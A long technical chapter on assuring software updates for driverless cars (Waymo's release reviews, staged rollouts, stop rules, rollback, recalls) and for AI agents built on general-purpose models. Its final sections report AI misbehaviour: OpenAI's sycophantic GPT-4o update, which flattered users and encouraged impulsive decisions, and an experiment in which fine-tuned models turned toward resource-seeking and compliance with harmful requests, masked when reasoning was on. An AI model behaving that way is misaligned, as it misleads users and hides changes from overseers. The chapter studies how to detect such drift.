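Even when the safety case is complete, somebody must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Favarò and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of how a company makes this decision. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the review to safety-relevant software updates as well as to new areas and new vehicle platforms. Somebody must therefore first judge which updates are relevant to safety, and an error in the change impact analysis could cause a release to miss the review.

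The table groups the twelve criteria by what they measure.

| Group | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Design and engineering | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above the risk target |
| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could succeed, and how much harm would follow |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test, and the risk from those that have not |
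| Driving | Collision avoidance | Results against a model driver when other road users cause a conflict |
| | Predicted collisions | Collisions per million miles, by severity, against an adjusted human rate |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars, especially near fast roads |
| | Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of violations in driving |
| | Vulnerable road users | Results for pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, drawn from all the criteria |
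| | High-severity risks | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Known problems and service | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each software bug, and whether engineers have dealt with it |
| | Risk management | Whether teams resolve risks above "very low" within set times |
| | Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new risks in service and leads to action, including suspension |

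Some of these criteria measure the company's work rather than the car's driving. For example, a release could drive well in every test and still fall short on risk management because teams had left known problems open past their deadlines.

Waymo also uses information outside the twelve criteria. It compares each release with earlier ones on a set of frequently measured indicators, and it separately checks whether staff are ready to run the service and handle incidents. New sensors or a new vehicle may get an extra review. When Waymo develops a new way of measuring safety, it usually treats the results as background information at first and may later make the measure a formal criterion. This gives engineers time to find faults in the measure, but in the meantime Waymo may give less weight to a risk that only the new measure reveals.

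### Three tiers of decision

Three groups of people at Waymo take part both in setting the targets before each evaluation cycle and in the release decision.

Each method has an owner who knows it in detail, proposes its targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and recommends whether to approve. The Safety Board makes the final decision. It has also approved the targets, either as the committee recommended them or with changes. Senior leaders can question the technical experts directly, so they need not rely on a summary to learn about a worrying result.

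A team of safety specialists writes the safety case. Because they neither developed nor carry out the methods it describes, they are more likely to notice a weak assumption. The people responsible for those methods check the descriptions for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

All these people work within the same company, and the Safety Board also decides on recalls. In 2024 Waymo's cars had a problem with hitting chains, gates and similar barriers. A software release dated 7 November made these collisions much less likely, and the whole fleet had it by 26 December. On 1 May 2025 the board decided to recall the older software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*. By then the cars had been running the improved software for four months, so the delay did not keep the old version on the road. But the company that had approved the earlier software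 was also responsible for officially declaring it defective.

### Approval with conditions

Approval usually comes with conditions. Favarò and colleagues describe four ways Waymo can limit the risk of a release it approves. It can exclude a difficult condition, such as dense fog, from the operating domain. It can cap the total mileage and divide that mileage among cities according to how well it understands each one. The same software may get a smaller allowance in one city than in another because the first has heavier rain, even if the operating domain permits rain in both. Waymo can also install the release gradually, with extra monitoring at the start.

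A mileage cap limits the harm an undiscovered fault can do. After 2 million test miles without a serious incident, the upper limit on version B's rate is 1.5 serious incidents per million miles. An operator that allows only 200,000 miles at first should therefore expect at most 0.3 serious incidents, or about a one-in-four chance of having any. The cap does not make the car safer for a child who steps out in front of it, so if the doubt concerns children, the operator would do better to keep version B away from schools, although children cross other streets too.

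Conditions of approval can also apply to people and equipment outside the car. When Waymo began returning to freeways in June 2026, it used new software to recognise road works. According to NHTSA, it also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones and to let remote staff give more help if a car entered one. An approval that depends on such measures should name who runs them and require the service to stop if they fail.

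Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes*, describe a stricter sequence from a German research project. Its four prototypes had to pass five release stages, from manual driving at about 5 km/h to a public demonstration on a test track. At each stage, a committee approved only that stage's operating conditions. The project reached the public demonstration in May 2023, with passengers in three of the vehicles. Five approvals suit a new prototype, but an operator that updates its fleet monthly would need to reserve such a sequence for the largest changes.

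### Judgement or fixed pass marks

Waymo's criteria have targets, but Favarò and colleagues publish no numbers for them. Managers also weigh the results together, and no criterion formally outranks another, so an outsider cannot tell from the paper whether a particular release should have passed.

Favarò and colleagues have good reason not to reduce the decision to one score. They write that it is "not currently achievable" to add up risks from such different sources numerically. A total would require numerical weights for risks as different as a car stranded on a fast road and a weakness that a hacker might exploit. It would also hide differences in the quality of the evidence, since a collision rate from simulation deserves less confidence than one from millions of miles of driving. Experts can consider such differences, and they can refuse a release because of a danger that nobody had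 thought to measure.

Individual behaviours can still have fixed limits, even without a total score. Favarò and colleagues accept that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks once they have agreed on what to measure. Until then, a company can describe a disappointing result as one signal among many, and outsiders cannot tell whether this is a balanced judgement or an excuse.

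The result of 77 late detections shows the difficulty. A board that relies on judgement might approve version B with a low mileage cap, on the grounds that its measured rate is better than version A's and the road-works change will prevent incidents. Under the fixed limit, version B fails. The operator could order a fresh test, but if the true rate is 7 per 1,000, the laboratory would need about 47,000 encounters for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 8 per 1,000.

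One sensible compromise is to let the board's judgement make the decision stricter but not more lenient. The board could refuse a release that meets every limit, for instance because of an unexplained swerve, but it could not approve one that fails a test on the short list of dangerous behaviours or misses the limit for children. For less serious measures, such as how often a car stops unnecessarily on a quiet street, it could weigh the results together.

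### Who signs, and what each signature is worth

For version B, the developer should sign to confirm that the release matches its safety case, and the operator should sign to put it into service. The laboratory signs only its own findings. A regulator also signs where the law requires permission. The table compares the kinds of approval.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Example of time needed |
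|---|---|---|---|
| Internal approval | Faults visible in any of the company's data | Assumptions that everyone in the company shares | Six days from Waymo's decision to correct the school-bus fault to the first corrected cars |
| Independent audit of the process | Missing procedures, or procedures that staff do not follow | A fault in one release | Several months at Waymo |
| Independent test of a release | Failures in the behaviours tested | Situations outside the test plan | 10 weeks to the report on version B |
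| Regulator's approval | Missing evidence or a risk the public should not have to accept | Updates that do not require an application | Over 18 months for Tesla's system in the Netherlands |

Of these, only internal approval can keep up with urgent repairs, but the company may miss the same thing twice. The school-bus recall covered every release from 20 August until the correction of 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, so the fault got through any readiness review in between. Waymo later said it believed its correction made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not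 yet have received the correction, which went out in stages. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, a condition Waymo could have set itself.

Waymo (2025) announced in the same month that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and checked that teams followed the procedures. They confirmed that the programme conformed to an industry guide and an international standard for safety cases. The announcement does not mention audits of individual releases, so the result is consistent with a faulty release reaching the road that autumn. Such an audit is worth repeating every year or two, but it cannot replace a test of version B.

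Regulators' checks vary by jurisdiction. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) compares nine US states and the District of Columbia, whose rules range from minimal baseline compliance to formal permits. California is among the strictest. Its new rules replaced the older ones after being approved on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). PYMNTS reports that manufacturers must submit detailed safety cases and that the DMV can approve, deny or revoke permits.

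A manufacturer in California needs a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation. Each modification adds requirements for mileage, safety-case evidence and paperwork, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). If the final list, like the 2025 proposal, omits retrained detectors, version B would not need a modification.

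One approval may also lead an operator to seek another. California's motor vehicle department approved a larger operating domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo then asked the state's utilities commission, which regulates passenger services, to approve an updated passenger safety plan dated January 2026. This sequence is reasonable for a new area, where passengers may face new risks, but too slow for correcting a fault.

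Other developers could copy the way the German project combined internal and independent review. An outside certification agency attended tests, reviewed the safety work and recommended for or against each release. Its recommendation went into the file that the release committee had to assess. The committee could still disagree with the agency, but anyone who read the file later would see the disagreement.

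### Signs of a weak decision

An assessor can often recognise a weak approval from the records, without repeating any tests. One sign is that the board has waived a criterion. A waiver can be justified, for example if a flooded track prevented a test of a function that the update does not affect. Every waiver should include the reason, the person responsible, a temporary restriction on the cars and an expiry date. If the board waives the same criterion in three consecutive releases, it has in effect dropped that criterion.

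If the records have timestamps, the assessor can easily find late changes to targets by comparing the date the board approved each target with the date of the first test results. The assessor should also check when the team decided what the file would contain, because a team that decides at the end can leave out a report with bad results. In the German project, the partners agreed at the concept stage which documents each release would need, so a missing report would be obvious.

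The assessor should also ask how often the board refuses a release. If one in ten releases should be refused, a careful board would have only about a 1.5% chance of approving 40 in a row. A long run of approvals may just mean that engineers withdraw bad releases before they reach the board, which the assessor can check in the records of withdrawn releases.

The safety reviewer should report to someone with no stake in the release date and be able to take an objection straight to the board. If the reviewer reports to the release manager, their pay and promotion depend on someone who will miss a deadline if they object. The board should record objections in its minutes even when it overrules them, so that if the fault later appears on the road, investigators can find out who warned of it and why the board went ahead.

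## Rolling out updates on a regular schedule

After the board approves a release, the operator still has to decide when to install it, how many cars get it first, and what would stop the rollout. These decisions limit the harm from faults that every earlier check missed.

### A calendar with fixed dates

Many software teams release on fixed dates. Changes that are ready by then go out, and the rest wait for the next release. The developer in the example releases every four weeks, and the table shows one release from start to finish.

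| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | On Monday the developer closes the list of changes (the freeze). Engineers compare version lists, trace effects and replay recorded drives |
| 2–3 | Engineers run the simulations, track tests and supervised drives that the analysis calls for |
| 4 | The developer revises the safety case, and the board decides |
| 5 | 5 cars receive the release |
| 6 | 25 cars |
| 7 | 125 cars |
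| 8 | All 500 cars |

A new release freezes every four weeks, so engineers test one while its predecessor spreads through the fleet.

Nobody may add changes after the freeze, because the test results from week 2 would then not apply to the software in week 4. If a change fails its tests, the developer removes it and repairs it for the next release. Engineers then repeat the tests affected by the removal, since other changes may have relied on the one removed. A developer can't remove one batch of training data from a retrained network without training the network again, so a network that fails its tests usually misses the release.

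Short, regular intervals make the freeze easier to enforce. A team that misses a date has to wait only four weeks for the next one. If the next release were six months away, managers would push hard to include half-tested work. The dates should fall on working days. They should also avoid weeks when driving conditions change, such as the start of the school year, because engineers can't easily tell whether the software or the new conditions caused a rise in near misses.

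Version B does not fit this calendar, because its laboratory test takes 12 weeks from the first meeting to the decision. The operator can run two calendars, with record-only and targeted updates every four weeks and system-wide updates once a quarter. By the time the board approves version B, the fleet may have received monthly changes that version B lacks. Merging those changes into version B would create a combination that the laboratory never tested. If the cars can do without the changes for a few weeks, the operator can deploy version B as tested, and the developer can add them back in the next monthly release.

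### Small releases or large ones

Suppose a developer makes 26 changes a year, each with a 2% chance of containing a harmful fault. The expected number of faults is about 0.5 a year however the changes are grouped, but smaller releases help engineers find a fault faster. If there are 13 releases with two changes each, the cause of a faulty release could be either change alone or the two together. If there are two releases with 13 changes each, engineers have 13 single changes and 78 pairs to consider.

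Small releases also deliver repairs sooner. A finished change waits an average of two weeks for the next freeze if freezes happen every four weeks, and 13 weeks if they happen every six months. Version B's road-works change would prevent about one serious incident every four weeks, so the longer wait would result in about three more incidents.

However, every release requires some fixed work, such as track testing and a board meeting, and a team that does this 13 times a year may start to skimp on it. Frequent releases also leave little time to learn how each version performs, and small losses can build up from one version to the next.

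The case for small releases is weaker for retrained networks, because almost any retraining means re-assessing the whole system. The developer should retrain less often and release each new network without other changes, so that the cause of any problem is easier to identify.

### A separate route for urgent fixes

Some faults cannot wait four weeks. The operator should first ask whether it can keep the cars away from the danger, as Waymo did with flooded roads. If it can't, or if the restriction would itself cause harm, an urgent fix is justified. The fix should be the smallest possible change to the release already in service, and the minimum checks should fit into a day or two:

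- Engineers reproduce the fault, then show that the repaired software no longer has it.
- A comparison of version lists confirms that nothing else has changed.
- The car passes the 2,000 simulated runs of the five behaviours that must never get worse.
- A real car starts, sleeps, wakes, drives and returns to the previous release without trouble.
- Someone who did not write the fix approves it.
- A few cars run it for several hours before the others receive it.

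The full assessment comes afterwards, at the level that the change impact analysis assigns. It needs a deadline, such as the next regular release. If the engineers miss the deadline, the operator should restrict the cars until they finish, because otherwise the temporary permission tends to become permanent.

Tesla went through most of these steps in a weekend. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021 it sent a release to customers testing an early version of its driver assistance system. By the next morning they were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla cancelled the release on cars that had not installed it. On cars that had, it switched off the warnings and emergency braking, restored older software, or did both. By Sunday evening engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a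 fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The fault appeared when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of its two computer chips was asleep. The chips then failed to communicate properly, the neural networks ran unevenly, and the car misjudged the speed of other vehicles. Tesla had not tested the update by driving a car in traffic straight after waking it. The first stage of the rollout was also large. The filing covers 11,704 cars, and Justia's *TESLA MODEL Y 2021* lists 11,728. Releasing the update to a few hundred cars first would probably have revealed the same fault by Sunday morning.

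A developer may be tempted to use the urgent route for features that missed the freeze. The assessor should therefore count how often the developer uses this route and check what else each fix contains. Waymo's urgent correction for school buses in November 2025 also included improvements to how the cars behave around stopped buses. These addressed the same danger, so including them was understandable, but they made the effect of the correction itself harder to measure.

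### Starting with a few machines

In a staged rollout, the operator installs a release in a small part of the fleet and extends it to more of the fleet only if monitoring results stay good. This method works best for catching faults that appear immediately.

CrowdStrike sells a program, called a sensor, that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. The company regularly sends the sensor small files of patterns to look for. One type of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. For months this did no harm, because every pattern of that type accepted anything in the last field. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a pattern that required a particular value there. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, which crashed the computer.

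CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) identifies several missing checks. No test had put a specific requirement in the 21st field, the sensor did not check how many values it had before reading one, and the company had not staged the release. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) explained that it had relied on tests from March, an automatic validator and the success of earlier patterns. None of those patterns had used the 21st field, so their success did not apply to the new pattern.

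CrowdStrike searched for affected computers among those online between 04:00 and 06:00 UTC, according to its *How To Identify Hosts Possibly Impacted By Windows Crashes* (2024). It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online. A trial on a few hundred computers would almost certainly have exposed the fault within minutes.

CrowdStrike classed the pattern files as configuration data, not code. An operator of driverless cars could make the same mistake with maps, speed limits or alarm thresholds, so these should go through the stages too. CrowdStrike now tests each file on a small group first, then releases it to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step. Customers can also choose when and where to accept the files.

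### What each stage can detect

A doubling in the rate of rare incidents takes much longer to detect than a fault that crashes the computer. Suppose version B raises the serious-incident rate from 1 to 2 per million miles, and the operator wants a test with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Over 10 million miles, version A would have 10 serious incidents on average. Under the Poisson model used earlier, it would have 16 or more 4.9% of the time, so the operator sets the alarm at 16. At the doubled rate, version B would average 20 incidents and reach 16 about 84% of the time. The test therefore needs about 10 million miles. All 500 cars drive 1 million miles a week and would need 10 weeks. A stage with 25 cars, or 5% of the fleet, would need 200 weeks, nearly four years, because those cars drive 50,000 miles a week.

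The next table repeats the calculation for two larger or more frequent signals, assuming 50 near misses for every serious incident under version A.

| Change to detect | Alarm | Miles needed | 25 cars | 125 cars | 500 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents double | 16 | 10 million | 200 weeks | 40 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Serious incidents rise tenfold | 2 | 300,000 | 6 weeks | 8 days | 2 days |
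| Near misses double | 16 | 200,000 | 4 weeks | 6 days | 1–2 days |

Early stages can therefore catch gross faults and changes in near misses, but not a modest change in how often rare harms occur. Even the whole fleet would need about 165 million miles, or more than three years, to detect a 20% rise in serious incidents. If a new release replaced version B after four weeks of full service, the fleet would have driven only 4 million miles on version B. An alarm triggered by nine incidents would then detect a doubling of the incident rate about 41% of the time.

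Waiting for serious incidents to reveal a doubled rate would also allow about 10 more of them over the 10 weeks than version A would have caused. Near misses give an earlier warning, but only if the update has not changed the ratio of near misses to serious incidents. Staging the rollout limits the harm in the meantime. In weeks 5 to 7 of the calendar, the cars with the new release drive 310,000 miles, so a doubled rate would add about 0.3 serious incidents, compared with about three if every car received the release at once.

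Waymo's school-bus fault was rare enough that it could have gone undetected in a stage like this. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week in October 2025. The 12 citations linked to the fault came within about seven weeks, or slightly less than one per million miles. In four weeks, 5% of the fleet would have driven 400,000 miles, with less than a 30% chance of receiving any citations. Waymo's chance of noticing the fault was probably higher, because its own monitoring finds some events that the police miss, including the first known one.

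A staged rollout cannot reveal a fault that the developer regards as correct behaviour. In October 2020 Tesla gave its early users a "rolling stop" function, which let cars pass some stop signs slowly without stopping. On 20 January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator that month, Tesla decided to disable it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. The cars had behaved as designed for 15 months. A reviewer could have found the fault before anyone wrote the code by comparing the requirement with traffic law.

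### Rules for stopping

A stop rule states in advance which events will halt a rollout. Without one, each event looks like an exception, and the people judging it usually want the release to continue. The operator could use these rules for the week in which 25 cars run version B:

| Event | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A car passes a stopped school bus, or fails on another behaviour that must never get worse | 1 | Stop widening, and keep version B out of that situation |
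| Serious incident | 1 | Stop widening until engineers know the cause |
| Near miss | 6 | Stop widening, and compare with the cars still running version A |
| A car stops sending its logs | 1 day | Take that car out of service |

Version A would have a serious incident in such a week only about 5% of the time, and six or more near misses about 4% of the time, so these limits would rarely stop a good release. The limits must rise with the number of cars. When all 500 run version B, a limit of one serious incident would halt the rollout in most weeks, because even version A averages one a week. A limit of four would be more suitable.

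Comparing cars that run version B with cars that still run version A also controls for rain, school holidays and new road works, because both groups drive in the same weeks. The operator should assign cars to the groups at random. If the first stage used only cars from the quietest district, the new release would look better than it is.

The engineer on duty should be able to stop a rollout without asking anyone, but only the board should be able to restart it. A needless pause at the 25-car stage delays the rollout by a few days.

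Waymo's freeway trouble in 2026 shows why the rule should set a numerical limit on incidents. After the closed-lane incidents of April and May, the company restricted freeway driving, and by 29 June every driverless car had the corrected software. But eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A rule that allowed at most one such incident a month would have ended freeway driving by 6 November.

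California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, and it was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

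The return to freeways in June had begun nine days after the first cars received the new software. An operator gathers no evidence about freeways while its fleet stays off them, so it should treat the end of a restriction like a new release. Cars with trained staff on board could go first, followed by a few driverless cars. To be 95% confident that the cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, the operator would need them to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering a closed lane.

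### When going back is unsafe

Rollback, which means returning the cars to the previous release, is the obvious response to a bad update. Each car should store the old release so it can switch without a long download. But the old release is safe only if nothing it depends on has changed.

The old release may no longer work if the operator has since fitted a new camera or if a server now sends maps in a format it can't read. It may also contain a security flaw that attackers learned about from the update that fixed it. In a country with type approval, the approval may no longer cover the old release. Engineers should therefore test the rollback before each rollout, including whether the old software can read data that the new software has saved.

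Rolling back an update also restores the earlier version's faults. A quarter of version A's serious incidents happened at road works. If version B turned out to be dangerous near schools, returning to version A would protect children but put road workers at risk again. The operator might do better to keep version B and exclude streets near schools, or to return to version A and exclude road works. It should choose between these options before the rollout, when there is time to compare the risks.

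The same difficulty arises when an operator switches off the faulty function. When Tesla disabled emergency braking on that Sunday in 2021, it removed the function's protection along with the sudden stops. This was reasonable for a day because every car had a driver, but a driverless car would have to stop carrying passengers.

A rollback undoes more work when a fault has gone unnoticed for longer. Waymo's school-bus fault first appeared in the release of 20 August 2025. By 30 October, when the company chose to send a correction, going back to the earlier software would also have undone more than two months of other work.

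A rollback must work even when the update has broken the machine. A computer that keeps crashing may be unable to download a fix, which helps explain why recovery from the CrowdStrike update took days. A car needs a small, separate program that restores the last working release if the new one fails to start. The operator should never switch software while a car is moving.

### Whether the first fix worked

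An urgent fix may not solve the problem, although people tend to assume it has. Waymo finished installing its school-bus correction on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the installation. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

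A query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and the period after the fix was probably much longer than the period before it, so the rate could have fallen even if most incidents came later. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires someone to notice the offence.

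At least one later incident had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake that correcting the driving software could not prevent. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigators.

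The evidence so far suggests that the November correction did not solve the whole problem, though it may have removed the original cause. Waymo should have tested a long wait at a school bus before the August release. It should also have tested the whole service, including the remote staff and the video they see, before declaring the problem fixed.

Field data can then show whether a fix works, if the operator counts encounters as well as failures. Suppose the 500 cars meet 1,000 stopped school buses a week and the faulty release wrongly passes five of them. After the fix, 600 encounters without a failure, less than a week's worth, would rule out the old rate with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at least ten times lower would take 6,000 such encounters, or six weeks of school. The operator should keep the cars away from school buses at pick-up and drop-off times until supervised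 drives have completed the first 600.

### The duty to report

In the United States, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days after it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. NHTSA (2021) cited this rule in an October 2021 letter asking Tesla about an update it had sent without a recall. The update was meant to help cars detect emergency vehicles' lights in the dark. Later that month, Tesla withdrew a faulty release. It decided on a recall three days after sending the release out and filed the report three days later.

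When a company "should have known" is debatable. In October 2025, Waymo's engineers identified the cause of the school-bus fault. On 24 November, Topka (2025) asked the company in an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had developed a fix. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, and the company filed its report eight days later.

Companies must also report certain crashes involving automated driving. When a Waymo car struck the child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA that day and filed the required report on 28 January. Passing a school bus need not be reported as a crash if the car touches no one, and NHTSA first investigated this behaviour after a video from Atlanta. An authority that wants to know about dangerous behaviour before it causes an injury should also require reports of selected violations, such as passing a stopped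 school bus or entering a closed lane.

A company that restricts where its vehicles can drive must still explain how it will repair them. When Waymo reported its flood recall, NHTSA noted the limits on where the cars could drive but still required Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

If the operator and developer are separate companies, their contract should set its own deadlines. The operator could report a serious incident to the developer within a day and keep the car's logs unaltered. The developer should warn every operator that uses the same release, because another fleet may meet the same situation the next day.

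### What the next release should be tested on

The freeze before each release is a natural deadline for applying lessons from the fleet. Every serious incident and every failure on the list of five behaviours should lead to a new test before the next release goes out. Even if engineers have not found the cause by then, they can reproduce the situation in simulation and vary it.

The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 is a good source for such a test. One of its cars obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. The missing test was one in which a person directing traffic disappears behind another vehicle. Engineers should vary how long the person stays hidden, what the last signal was and whether a second officer gives a different one.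 They should do the same for a school crossing guard or a worker with a stop sign, because the car may lose track of these people just as easily.

Some incidents require changes beyond the driving tests. After the wrong answer about the school bus, the next assessment should measure how often remote staff answer correctly when shown recorded scenes, including poor video and buses partly hidden by traffic. If they wrongly answer "No" once in 200 times, the software could require a second person to agree before the car moves.

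Reported incidents are a biased sample. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and the bus in the January incident carried cameras that film passing cars. In a city without such cameras, the same behaviour might go unrecorded. The operator should also review a random sample of ordinary encounters, perhaps 200 a month with school buses and 200 with lane closures. If reviewers find failures that the automatic monitoring missed, engineers need to fix the monitoring before relying on it for the next rollout.

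## Updating AI agents built on general-purpose models

Unlike the operator of the 500 cars, a business that runs a software agent often cannot look up which release the agent is running or decide when to replace it. Such an agent usually combines the business's own instructions and tools with a general-purpose model, a large AI model that one company trains and many others use for unrelated tasks. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider may replace it without changing the agent's name, instructions or access to the business's systems.

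Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. It handles 10,000 requests a week and completes 95% of them correctly. The agent has no fixed operating domain like a car's, because customers can write anything, in any language, and attach any document. It also has no agreed human benchmark like the crash rates governments publish for human drivers, because nobody publishes how often shop staff refund the wrong order. The shop can measure its own staff or use the agent's previous version as the baseline.

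Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, warns that providers update models without changing their names. He cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An operator whose agent runs on such a model receives a system-wide update without a version list.

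### A procedure for the operator

The shop should first keep the model from changing by choosing a dated version, which many providers offer alongside a general name that leads to the latest one. It should also record everything else that affects the agent's behaviour, because changing any of it is also an update. This includes the agent's standing instructions (the system prompt), its tools and permissions, and how long the model may reason before it answers.

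The shop cannot compute a checksum for weights it never receives, so it has to trust the provider's label. Running the same 100 tasks every week gives a partial check. But models vary from one run to the next, so the shop must first measure how much two runs of an unchanged model differ. Kaplan reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found such variation in OpenAI models from 2023, where the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

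The contract should require the provider to give notice, for example 60 days, before it retires a version, and to describe what the new one changes. This gives the shop time to rerun its own task tests. A model's scores in mathematics or coding are weak evidence of how well it handles refunds, so the shop should take tasks from its own records, where it knows the right outcome. It should run them on a copy of its order system, with a payment account that moves no money. If another AI model grades the results, the same grader should judge both versions. As Kaplan points out, the grader's errors then largely cancel out in the comparison, unless the versions differ in a way the grader can't detect.

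A new version should start with limited permissions. An agent that handles refunds, for example, might at first only draft them for staff to approve, then issue refunds of up to $50 on its own, and later up to $200. The payment system should enforce these limits. An instruction in the system prompt is a weaker safeguard, because an updated model may follow instructions less reliably than the old one.

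The shop should keep the old version available until the new one has worked well for several weeks. Whether it can do so depends on the provider, so the shop also needs a fallback that it has already tested, such as another company's model or staff who can take over. Using a model with downloadable weights avoids this dependence because nobody else can change the shop's copy, but the shop then has to find and fix the model's faults itself.

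### How many test runs

The number of runs depends on how small a fall in performance the shop wants to detect. If p₁ is the old success rate and p₂ the new one, each version needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The value z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 340 runs per version.

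| Fall in success rate | Extra failures per week | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 1,000 | 110 |
| 95% to 90% | 500 | 340 |
| 95% to 93% | 200 | 1,740 |
| 95% to 94% | 100 | 6,400 |

If the old version completes 323 of its 340 runs, the shop should treat 312 or fewer completed runs by the new version as a drop in performance. A new version with a true success rate of 93% would still pass this test about 70% of the time. The shop, like a car developer, should therefore also compare each version with the last one it tested thoroughly.

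Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. If the old version alone succeeds on 6% of tasks and the new version alone on 1%, about 170 tasks are enough. Repeating a few tasks many times is much less useful. The shop could reach 340 runs by running 34 tasks ten times each, but if repeats of a task have a correlation of 0.5, those runs provide only as much information as about 62 independent ones. Kaplan accounts for this in his own tests by counting 30 questions, each worded six ways, as 30 independent questions instead of 180.

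These tests provide little information about rare, serious mistakes. Even if the new version never pays a fraudster in 340 runs, by the rule of three the true rate could still be almost 0.9%, or nearly 90 such payments a week. The shop has to rely on the agent's limited permissions to contain these mistakes.

Averages can also hide a change in behaviour. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Both became more inclined to seek resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests, but a single score across all his questions would not have shown the change. One of the models can reason step by step before answering. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share of the training advice grew, but with reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when that share was three-quarters. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately,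 so ordinary updates may have much smaller effects. Even so, an operator that shortens a model's reasoning to save money should repeat its tests at the new setting.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

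OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testing of an update that combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

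The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because people who enjoy flattery may give it a thumbs-up. A larger trial would have made the result more precise without correcting this bias. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had a requirement but no test for it. Engineers could have found this gap by checking every requirement against the list of release tests.

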